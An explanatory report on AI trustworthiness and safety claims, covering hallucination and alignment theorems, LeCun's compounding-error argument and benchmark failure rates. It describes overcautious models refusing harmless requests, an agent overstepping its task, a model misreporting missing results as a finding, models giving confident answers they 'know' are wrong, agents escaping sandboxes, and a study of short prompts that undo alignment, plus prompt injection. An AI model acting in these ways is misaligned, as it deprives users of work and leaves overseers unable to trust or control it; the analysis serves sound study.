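# Whether AI models can be made reliably trustworthy, and how commercial incentives shape claims about their safety

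## What would it mean for a language model to be reliably trustworthy?

A language model is an AI system that its developer trains on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to answer questions and carry out tasks as the developer wants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The companies that sell these models tell customers, investors and governments how safe they are, and they profit when people believe them. This report examines whether the models are dependable enough to deserve trust, and how far anyone can rely on what their makers say about them.

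Both depend on what "trustworthy" means, and people use the word in several senses. To distinguish them, suppose a company offers a model that answers medical questions, and a parent asks it how much of a painkiller a feverish three-year-old can safely take.

### Where the answer comes from

In ordinary software, a programmer would have written a rule for that question, using a table of body weights and doses and a line of code to look up the child's dose. If the dose came out wrong, someone could find the faulty line. A language model is instead a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Training sets those strengths, which engineers call weights, and no line of code contains the dosing rule.

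Developers train a model in stages, starting by collecting and cleaning a vast body of text. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and each time it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal of medicine from the medical text in its training data. It has also learned whatever was wrong or out of date in that text. *TRUSTLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of 16 models, gave this as a reason why models often struggle to answer truthfully.

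A base model continues text, and post-training makes it behave like an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward it for answers that human raters prefer, and reward it for completing tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics or code. They then build the model into a product with a chat window, filters that block harmful requests or replies, and perhaps web search. If they also give the model tools and let it act over many steps, it becomes an agent, which could order the child's prescription as well as talk about it.

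Developers choose a model's training examples and rewards, but nobody writes its behaviour directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers often cannot explain what a model does, predict how it will fail or show that it won't. Most of what anyone knows about how a model will behave therefore comes from observing what it has already done. But a parent using it at two in the morning may ask a question that nobody has tested in those words.

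### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whoever is trusted. Either can easily exist without the other. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff as a case of misplaced trust, and the parents who feared the measles vaccine more than measles as a case of misplaced mistrust. She also rejects a seller's argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, answering that "they jolly well can". By the same reasoning, having a billion users does not show that a language model is trustworthy.

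Reliance is weaker than trust. Annette Baier illustrates the difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the essay that set the terms for much of the later debate. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, which means accepting that they could harm you and expecting that they won't. She describes a shopkeeper whose customers rely on his concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this does not conflict with his profits.

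Other philosophers have found counterexamples to the view that trust means relying on someone's good will. We seem to trust strangers without assuming they wish us well, and a confidence trickster depends on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some rival accounts replace good will with self-interest or moral commitment. Others leave out motive and treat trust as a judgement that the risk is low. On that view, one can trust a machine as readily as a person.

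Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, rejects that last step. The paper criticizes a European Commission expert group's call for "trustworthy AI". A machine can be competent and inspire confidence, and people can be vulnerable to what it does, but Ryan holds that these conditions amount only to reliance. On Ryan's account, trust also requires a party that can be motivated by someone's reliance on it or be held responsible for its actions, and AI is neither. Ryan worries that calling the machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. Some theorists argue that developers cannot fairly be held responsible for systems that learn and act beyond their control. Ryan replies that any firm putting a product on the market is responsible for the harm it causes, and that a carmaker could not escape responsibility for a crash by saying the car had made the decision.

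This disagreement is partly about the word "trust". Someone who accepts Ryan's conclusion still needs to know whether the medical model gives safe doses. But the argument correctly separates the parent's reliance on the model from their trust, or lack of trust, in the company behind it. Baier's shopkeeper is then a fair comparison for an AI developer. Profit gives the company one reason to keep the product safe, and the hard cases are those where profit and safety conflict.

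Motive also matters to someone who cares only about reliance. Ryan borrows from the philosopher Nancy Potter the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the sanctions last. Something similar can be true of a model even if it has no feelings. If training has in effect shaped it to produce answers that raters like, it will give safe doses where the raters could recognise one, but there is no assurance that it will elsewhere. This is why there is a separate notion of alignment, meaning the degree to which a model pursues what its developer and users intend, including in cases no instruction covers.

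Alignment includes staying within the task one was given. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because he took charge of more than the parents had left to him. A medical agent would overstep in the same way if it answered the question about the painkiller and then cancelled the child's other prescriptions without being asked.

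### The NIST characteristics

The US standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sidesteps the question of good will and treats trustworthiness as a bundle of properties that an organisation can work on. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising, lists seven. Applied to the medical model they come out roughly like this:

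| Characteristic | What it would ask of the medical model |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Correct doses, day after day, for the questions parents really ask |
| Safe | No answer that endangers a child's life or health |
| Secure and resilient | Resistance to attack, and a harmless way of failing when something breaks |
| Accountable and transparent | A company that answers for errors and is open about how it built the model |
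| Explainable and interpretable | Reasons for a dose that a parent or nurse can follow |
| Privacy-enhanced | No leak of the child's medical details |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Answers as good for one group of patients as for another |

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for its other characteristics of trustworthiness. It defines reliability, following an international standard, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. How demanding this is depends on the conditions, which could be tidy exam questions or questions from a tired parent who misspells the drug and forgets to mention the child's weight. NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody anticipated. For language models, those circumstances include people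 trying to break them.

The characteristics conflict with each other, and NIST offers no formula for resolving the conflicts. For example, Sun and colleagues found that some of the models they tested, including Meta's Llama 2, were so cautious that they refused harmless requests. A medical model that declines every question about doses will never give a wrong one, but it is no use to the parent. The researchers also found no universally accepted criteria for trustworthiness and drew up their own list of eight, including truthfulness and "machine ethics". NIST's list has no heading for either of these, or for alignment.

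A model that meets its specification may still be untrustworthy, because the specification may be wrong. *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient, because trustworthiness also depends on how the whole system and its users interact, and on whether the specification is correct and useful in the user's situation. A model could reproduce the standard dosing table without error and still harm a child with liver disease if nobody had thought to make it ask about liver disease.

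A usable definition of trustworthiness has to name a purpose. A language model is trustworthy for a stated use if it is reliable, robust and aligned enough for that use, and if there is evidence of this that others can check. Princeton University researchers point out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an agent with 90% accuracy may do well enough as an assistant to a person who checks its work but be inadequate on its own. Similarly, a model that gives drug doses can be good enough for a nurse who looks up every dose afterwards, but not for a parent who relies on it alone.

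### Error, misuse and misalignment

Failures differ in who, if anyone, is working against the developer's intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy, separate mistakes, misuse and misalignment. (They add "structural" harms, which arise from many people and systems interacting and which no single party could have prevented.)

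A mistake is an honest error. The medical model makes one when it gives twice the safe dose because its training text contained little about that drug, or when it cites a dosing guideline that does not exist. A false statement presented as fact is usually called a hallucination.

Misuse occurs when a user seeks a model's help to cause harm. For example, someone might ask how much of a painkiller would kill an elderly relative without arousing suspicion. An accurate answer could help the user commit murder. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and account checks.

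A model is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. Suppose raters preferred calm, confident replies, and the model now tells a parent that a child's fever needs no doctor, although it has learned enough medicine to give the right warning. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny but that it "knows" are incorrect. They use "know" very broadly, to include a bias that training has made instinctive. The word doesn't imply that the system is conscious or trying to hide anything.

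These risks have different remedies. Testing and gradual release reduce mistakes. To prevent misuse, developers restrict and monitor what people can do with the model. To guard against misalignment, they must also restrict and monitor the model itself, which Shah and colleagues propose treating as an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues focus on harm on the scale of humanity and set mistakes aside as a problem standard engineering can handle, but a mistake may well be the most likely danger to one child with a fever.

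Fixing one failure in a model can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some approaches could in principle avoid this. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but the problem already exists on a smaller scale, because a model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is more useful to malicious users as well as well-meaning ones.

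Real cases will not always fit neatly into one category. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page then acts against a user who did nothing wrong. A parent who gets a reassuring but wrong answer cannot tell whether it came from a gap in the training text or from a learned habit of pleasing people.

### How much is someone claiming?

"The model is safe" can mean that it usually behaves well. This is a claim about averages, and most test scores support nothing stronger. Leading models had passed medical examinations by 2025, yet in one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions. Newer models may do much better, but a model that answered a million questions a day and got 99.9% of them right would still give a thousand wrong answers.

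Averages also don't show the pattern of failures. The Princeton researchers note that two models can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks every time. A hospital can block questions about infants if the medical model always gets infant doses wrong, but it can't block errors this way if they are random. Accuracy scores also count a badly formatted reply and a fatal dose as equal failures. The researchers therefore propose measuring, separately from accuracy, a system's consistency, robustness, predictability (whether it can signal when it is likely to be wrong) and the severity of its failures.

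A much stronger claim is that the model behaves well even in the worst case, including when a question is oddly worded, an illness is unfamiliar, or a user spends a week trying to trick it. A single lethal answer would refute this claim, but testing cannot establish it because nobody can try every question.

A developer may also claim to have evidence that would convince a sceptic. This claim concerns what others can verify, and it can accompany either a modest or an ambitious claim about behaviour. A medical model might be safe in every case even though its developer cannot show it. Assurances are not enough because, as O'Neill (2009) observes in *The quest for trustworthiness*, untrustworthy people have to offer them too, to hide that they are untrustworthy. People need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in a form they can use. O'Neill asks how inexpert patients can judge medical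 experts. Patients rely on indirect signs such as qualifications and professional codes, but the parent has few equivalents for a language model.

A safety case might persuade a sceptic. Engineers use the term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, or that it has the ability but determined testers could not get past the safeguards easily enough for the remaining risk to matter.

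### What developers publish

A safety claim is a public statement that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected, such as "Patients can safely use this model without a doctor." A test result, such as a score of 95% on a medical examination, is not enough to support that claim without further argument about whether the examination resembles real use and how harmful the wrong answers could be.

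Developers make many of their safety claims in two kinds of document. A system card is a report published with a model that describes its tests, results and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company tests whether a model can help someone cause severe harm and adds security and restrictions if it can. Under a similar policy, the developer of the medical model might test whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The wrong dose for a three-year-old falls below the policy's threshold, so a reader would have to look for that error in the system card.

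People disagree about whether any language model can justify the stronger claims. Some think developers can make models dependable enough for one use after another by improving current methods of training, testing and monitoring. Others think language models are the wrong design, because a system that learns its behaviour from text and rewards can never offer the guarantees that high-stakes uses need. A third view is that trust has to come from the whole system around the model, from the filters, human checks, limits on access and legal liability that would catch the wrong dose before it reached the child.

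## Is there a reason in principle why language models cannot be trusted?

Some critics think better training will never make language models dependable, because the fault lies in how the models work. Several have offered mathematical proofs. The theorems are mostly sound as mathematics. The main dispute is over their assumptions, and whether those assumptions must hold for the products people use.

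### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a language model has learned from a million posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when. No rule determines what a person eats, so someone who hadn't seen a post couldn't work out whether it was true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a model would invent arbitrary facts like these, even if everything in its training data were true.

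Suppose 200,000 of the million posts each report a lunch that appears nowhere else in the data. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, 20%, as an estimate of the chance that the next post will report a lunch not in the data. (If many facts have turned up only once, many more have probably yet to turn up.) A model that predicts text accurately has to allow for this, so about 20% of the lunches it describes will be new. It cannot tell which new lunches are true, and because anyone could have eaten anything anywhere, the false ones are so much more numerous that nearly all the new lunches it describes will be false.

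Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, where n is the number of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

With a million posts, the last term is 0.007, and for lunches the term before it is close to zero. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its statements about lunch.

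The result depends heavily on the model being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and a calibrated model likewise produces each kind of statement about as often as it really occurs. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction, but post-training can push it away. If miscalibration were 0.15, the bound in the example would fall to 4.3%, and at 0.2 it would vanish. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

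The theorem also does not cover every kind of fact. It gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about sums and other things that follow from a rule. The usual dose of a common painkiller for a three-year-old appears on many pages, so the theorem gives the parent of the feverish child no reason to expect a wrong answer about it. It does apply to facts such as a side effect that one doctor reported once. The framework also has an odd notion of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" in this sense whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is correct.

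### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model as the sorter, by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

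error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid replies ÷ wrong replies) − miscalibration

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If a calibrated model misjudges whether birthday statements are valid 10% of the time, it will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong when asked to produce them.

A model can fail to sort true statements from false ones because the facts are arbitrary, or because the model itself is poor. A better model helps when the model is the problem. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D.

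All this concerns base models, and Kalai and colleagues say explicitly that hallucination is inevitable only in those. Their counterexample for finished products is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They argue that finished products still hallucinate because developers train models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under those rules, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right gets a higher average score than "I don't know".

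They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is right with probability p then averages p − 9(1−p) = 10p − 9 points by answering, and zero by saying "I don't know". Answering gains half a point on average at 95% confidence but loses one point at 80%, so at 80% the model should abstain. The parent would want a high threshold for doses, and a novelist looking for ideas might want none.

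Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in hallucination being curable, but anyone can check the algebra. A better objection is that abstaining can mean leaving out correct answers. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or omit some valid ones. Search doesn't remove the problem either, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The theorems rule out only a model that answers everything and is never wrong.

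### A world built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a more sweeping conclusion using diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinities are larger than others. The argument can be pictured as a table with a row for every language model of the kinds now in use, at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible question. We can then define a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal, so that every model is wrong about something. If the right answer to question 100 instead differs from the answers of all the first 100 models, and likewise for every other question, then each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

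The proof assumes very little about the models, which makes it general but limits what anyone can conclude from it. It applies to any computer program that learns only from examples of questions and their answers, so it cannot be a reason to prefer some other kind of program. Xu and colleagues constructed the world in the proof for that purpose, and nothing suggests that children's medicine is such a world. They also identify real tasks that today's models fail at, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, but that list doubles in length with each extra letter and would eventually be too long for any computer to produce.

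Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers will never hallucinate, and that the theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a database or other outside source of knowledge. They still conclude that language models without such aids or human control cannot be used automatically for safety-critical decisions. That may well be good advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, which has no bearing on how often a model will be wrong about any given subject.

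Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) made this reply precise in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They proved that, with enough correct training data drawn from the same questions that users will ask, an algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, even though it still hallucinates on infinitely many questions. This is possible because infinitely many errors can together be very rare. If you toss a coin until it comes up tails, for instance, there are infinitely many ways to begin with at least 20 heads (20, 21, 22 and so on), but together they happen about once in a million attempts.

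Nobody would use their algorithm in practice. It memorises the answers to short questions and returns a blank for everything else, and the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are more than 10^71 possible strings of 50 letters and spaces. They have shown that the diagonal argument does not explain the hallucinations people actually meet, which must come from the data or the training method. Whether any developer can get the hallucination rate low enough for a given use still has to be measured.

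### Prompts that undo alignment

A model that can give the right answer may still behave badly, so alignment has its own impossibility theorems. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before anyone types a prompt, the ill-behaved source has a small weight, α. A prompt that the ill-behaved source would be likely to produce and the other would not raises that weight, which makes ill-behaved output more likely. Each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source by about e^β, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart.

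It follows that some prompt can bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved source's, and that it need be no longer than this many sentences:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Suppose training has cut the weight of the bad source to one in 100 million. With β = 5, the low end of what Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models, and ε = 0.1, the formula implies that an attacker needs about four and a half sentences. If the developer then cuts that weight by another factor of 100, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence. Choosing the best-behaved of 1,000 replies adds only about one and a half sentences. On this model, training that makes bad behaviour rarer does little against a determined attacker unless it removes the behaviour altogether.

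Wolf and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 2. They trained a copy to be the opposite of agreeable, fed sentences written by the copy to the original, and found that the original began to behave badly within a few sentences. They also found that β was about five times larger in the post-trained version than in the base model. This suggests that training on human ratings may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger, though they leave that as a conjecture.

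The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved source stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and that it remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Real models do not come with two labelled parts, so the experiment had to use a specially trained stand-in for the bad one. The theorem also covers only the next sentence that a model with fixed weights produces, not a product that limits the length of prompts, bans suspicious accounts or withholds a bad reply. Picking the best of 1,000 replies fails because the system still has to send one of them, whereas a filter can send none.

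More recently, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derived an upper limit on what any alignment algorithm can achieve. But the limit applies to a fixed base model and a fixed reward, and developers can change both.

### Can anyone verify alignment?

Even if a model were perfectly aligned, perhaps nobody could confirm it. The argument for this uses a theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

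*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is a recent version of the argument and includes a short proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. For any program X, one can build a second program that first runs X and then, if X stops, gives correct doses to anyone who asks. If X never stops, the second program never answers, so it is a correct dosing program exactly when X stops. A universal test for correct dosing programs could therefore be used to find out whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for "aligned" or "harmless".

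Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on every program, but engineers can and do prove properties of individual programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) goes further, arguing that even for arbitrary machines, Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether one can decide that a machine is moral or contained.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem and recommend building systems that people can check, using parts whose properties have already been proved. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output and then stops, so in theory someone could test it on every possible input. But a 125-character question takes up about 1,000 bits, which allows 2^1000 inputs, or roughly 10^301, too many to test in practice.

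An easier approach, described by Melo and colleagues, is to have a "judge" program check every reply and replace any it rejects with a harmless stock reply. For the medical model, the judge could be a few lines of ordinary code that block any dose above the maximum for the child's weight. If the code reads the dose correctly and the parent has typed the right weight, the system will never recommend an overdose, whatever happens inside the network.

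It is much harder to write a judge for everything else the parent needs. Nobody has a formula for when a fever needs a doctor, let alone for good advice in general. Agents are harder still to judge, because a judge that approves each step may miss harm that builds up over many steps, and a model running in a loop may never stop. Melo and colleagues would force the model to halt after a set number of steps, which makes the agent's behaviour checkable in principle but doesn't ensure that the behaviour is good.

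### LeCun's compounding errors

The best-known argument against language models comes from Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award who was Meta's chief AI scientist. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of introducing an error, and that the answer never recovers from one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1−e)^n. For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens, it is about one in 22,000. Training can reduce e, but if e stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

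LeCun has concluded from this that auto-regressive language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he said this at a seminar in September 2025.

The arithmetic is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) notes that the argument assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). If errors still average one per 1,000 tokens but come in bursts of ten rather than independently, about 90% of 1,000-token answers will contain no errors, because the same number of mistakes falls on far fewer answers.

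Recovering from errors matters even more. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 per token, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises from 37% to 99%. There is some evidence that models do recover. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites cases in which error rates fall at certain points in a text, and observes that taking the most common of several answers improves results on reasoning problems. That would be hard to explain if errors always accumulated as an answer got longer.

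One error can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model of this but does not fit it to data. LeCun and his critics disagree about whether later tokens undo earlier errors. A newer theorem in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) can't settle that disagreement, because it assumes they never do. Writing one word at a time is not a defect in itself, and Kalai and colleagues remark that people speak that way too.

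Progress since 2023 is evidence against the formula. Computer programs and mathematical arguments are long, and one mistake can ruin them, so compounding errors should do the most damage there. Yet models have become very good at both. LeCun himself said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works well for coding and mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of a Korea Herald story. But he objected that most of the real world is much less predictable than language. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

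This claim is about what language models can learn, and it could be true even if the compounding argument is wrong. LeCun proposes building a "world model" instead, a system that learns physical cause and effect and predicts the results of actions. He also has a stake in the outcome. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own start-up, AMI.

### Would another design do better?

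Other critics want designs that people can inspect or prove things about. The diagonal argument and Rice's theorem don't support their position, because both apply to computer programs of every kind. They must argue that some designs are easier to check than others.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies stated rules of logic to stated facts. *The probability that artificial general intelligence will be …*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of the weakness he has in mind. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was given two premises, one about a moon of green cheese and the other about cows chewing cud, and asked whether the first follows from the pair. It obviously does, but the model said no, apparently because it judged whether the moon is made of cheese instead of whether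 the conclusion follows. Jacob Browning and LeCun replied to Marcus that hybrids are unnecessary because symbolic reasoning can emerge within a neural network.

Later progress partly supports both sides. Success in mathematics and code supports Browning and LeCun, since both consist of manipulating symbols. But developers have also connected their models to calculators, search engines and programs that run code, and Marcus counted such tools as evidence for his view in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). A hybrid's advantage for the parent is that a pharmacist can inspect the rule that multiplies weight by dose. But the network still has to work out from a worried message which drug the parent means, and nobody can inspect that step in the same way.

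Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they deploy it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, sets out three requirements: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it won't. Language models that are good at mathematics and code should make the proofs easier to write, but they help much less with the world model and the specification. A proof that an agent will not harm a patient is only as reliable as the model of the patient used in the proof, and medicine has no complete model of the human body.

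Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, would rather build AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It would attach probabilities to its answers, and developers could use it to veto dangerous actions by other systems. Attaching probabilities fits well with the results on hallucination, because a system that can report 60% confidence does not have to present a guess as fact.

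It is less clear that a system can stay non-agentic once people use it. Someone who repeatedly asks a question-answering system what to do next, and follows its answers, has built something close to an agent, so Melo and colleagues' warning about loops applies here too. Commercial pressure also pushes developers toward agents, because customers want work done as well as questions answered. The growth of agents in 2026 has made Bengio's worry more pressing and made it harder to persuade people to adopt his remedy.

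### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this debate wrongly treats safety as a property of the model. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is safe depends on who asked for it and what happens next, and that the model usually lacks both pieces of information. A phishing email may look just like an honest one. The danger is in the link or attachment, which the email provider is better placed to catch than the model that wrote the text. Likewise, a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or a would-be murderer, and more training will not enable the model to distinguish them.

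Most of the ways around the theorems rely on parts of the system outside the network, such as databases, dose limits, filters and step counters. Even LeCun, a critic of language models, makes a similar point about agents that went astray in 2026. He blamed the leaky "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

But the model still matters. A sandbox has to be stronger if the agent inside keeps trying to get out, and a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download loses control of the filters around it. Designers of outside checks also need to know where the model is likely to fail. Communications of the ACM's *In Large Language Models We Trust?* wrongly argues that hallucination is inevitable because models feed their own output back in, but its comparison with chips is useful. Chip makers test how fast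 a chip can run before it makes errors, and publish the limit. Nobody has defined a comparable safe operating range for a language model, so designers must partly guess what their checks will have to catch.

The checks can also fail on the same answers as the model. If a medical model gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers and a filter catches 99% of dangerous doses, one answer in 100,000 gets through with a dangerous dose. But if the filter is another language model trained on the same outdated web pages, it may approve the same doses that the first model gets wrong, and it will then add very little protection.

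## How often do current models fail, in ordinary use and when people try to misuse them?

Language models have no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the task and on what counts as failure. A model can score near the top on standard tests, called benchmarks, and still produce work that an employer would reject. Misuse needs separate figures because malicious users look for the conditions in which safeguards fail.

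### Office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has given models the jobs its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

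*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same test, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score of 65%. Their output met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. If a person had submitted any of this work, it would have needed revision or been discarded.

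A model can have a high average score without finishing any task. Suppose a task has ten checklist items and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. If the chance rises to 90%, it will meet all ten about 35% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real items are not independent, as LeCun's critics pointed out about tokens, and some matter much more than others.

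Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from but still produced a graph too cluttered to read easily. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

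A cluttered graph harms nobody, and readers can see the problem. The false finding is more like the wrong dose for the feverish child, because someone who read only the write-up would have had no reason to doubt it.

Epoch's test covers one organisation's research work, so it is a poor guide to how a model will handle a question about a fever. It also favours tasks that models cannot yet do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate how much of the job models can do.

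Developers' own figures show progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the newer model needs about 47% less time per task. Neither score shows customers whether the agent, when it fails, tends to get stuck on a form or to submit the wrong one.

### Wrong answers and declined questions

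A model asked for a fact can be right, be wrong or decline to answer. Its hallucination rate depends on how the tester treats the questions it declines. Suppose a tester asks two models 100 medical questions each. The first gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second gets 68 right and 7 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 25.

The first model is slightly more accurate, but a parent should prefer the second. Of the 75 answers the second model gives, 7 are wrong, or about 9%, compared with 30% for the first. A tester might instead look only at the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and count how often it gives a wrong answer rather than declining, as it should. The first model does so every time, and the second does so on 7 of 32 questions, or 22%. A headline could therefore truthfully put the second model's hallucination rate at 7%, 9% or 22%, depending on whether the writer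 divides the seven errors by all the questions, the answers given or the questions missed.

Test designers favour hard questions because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between models. Failure rates on such tests will therefore usually be higher than in everyday conversation. But even a low error rate per statement can produce errors in many replies when the replies are long. If 1% of a model's statements are false and each reply contains 20 statements, about 18% of replies will contain at least one false statement.

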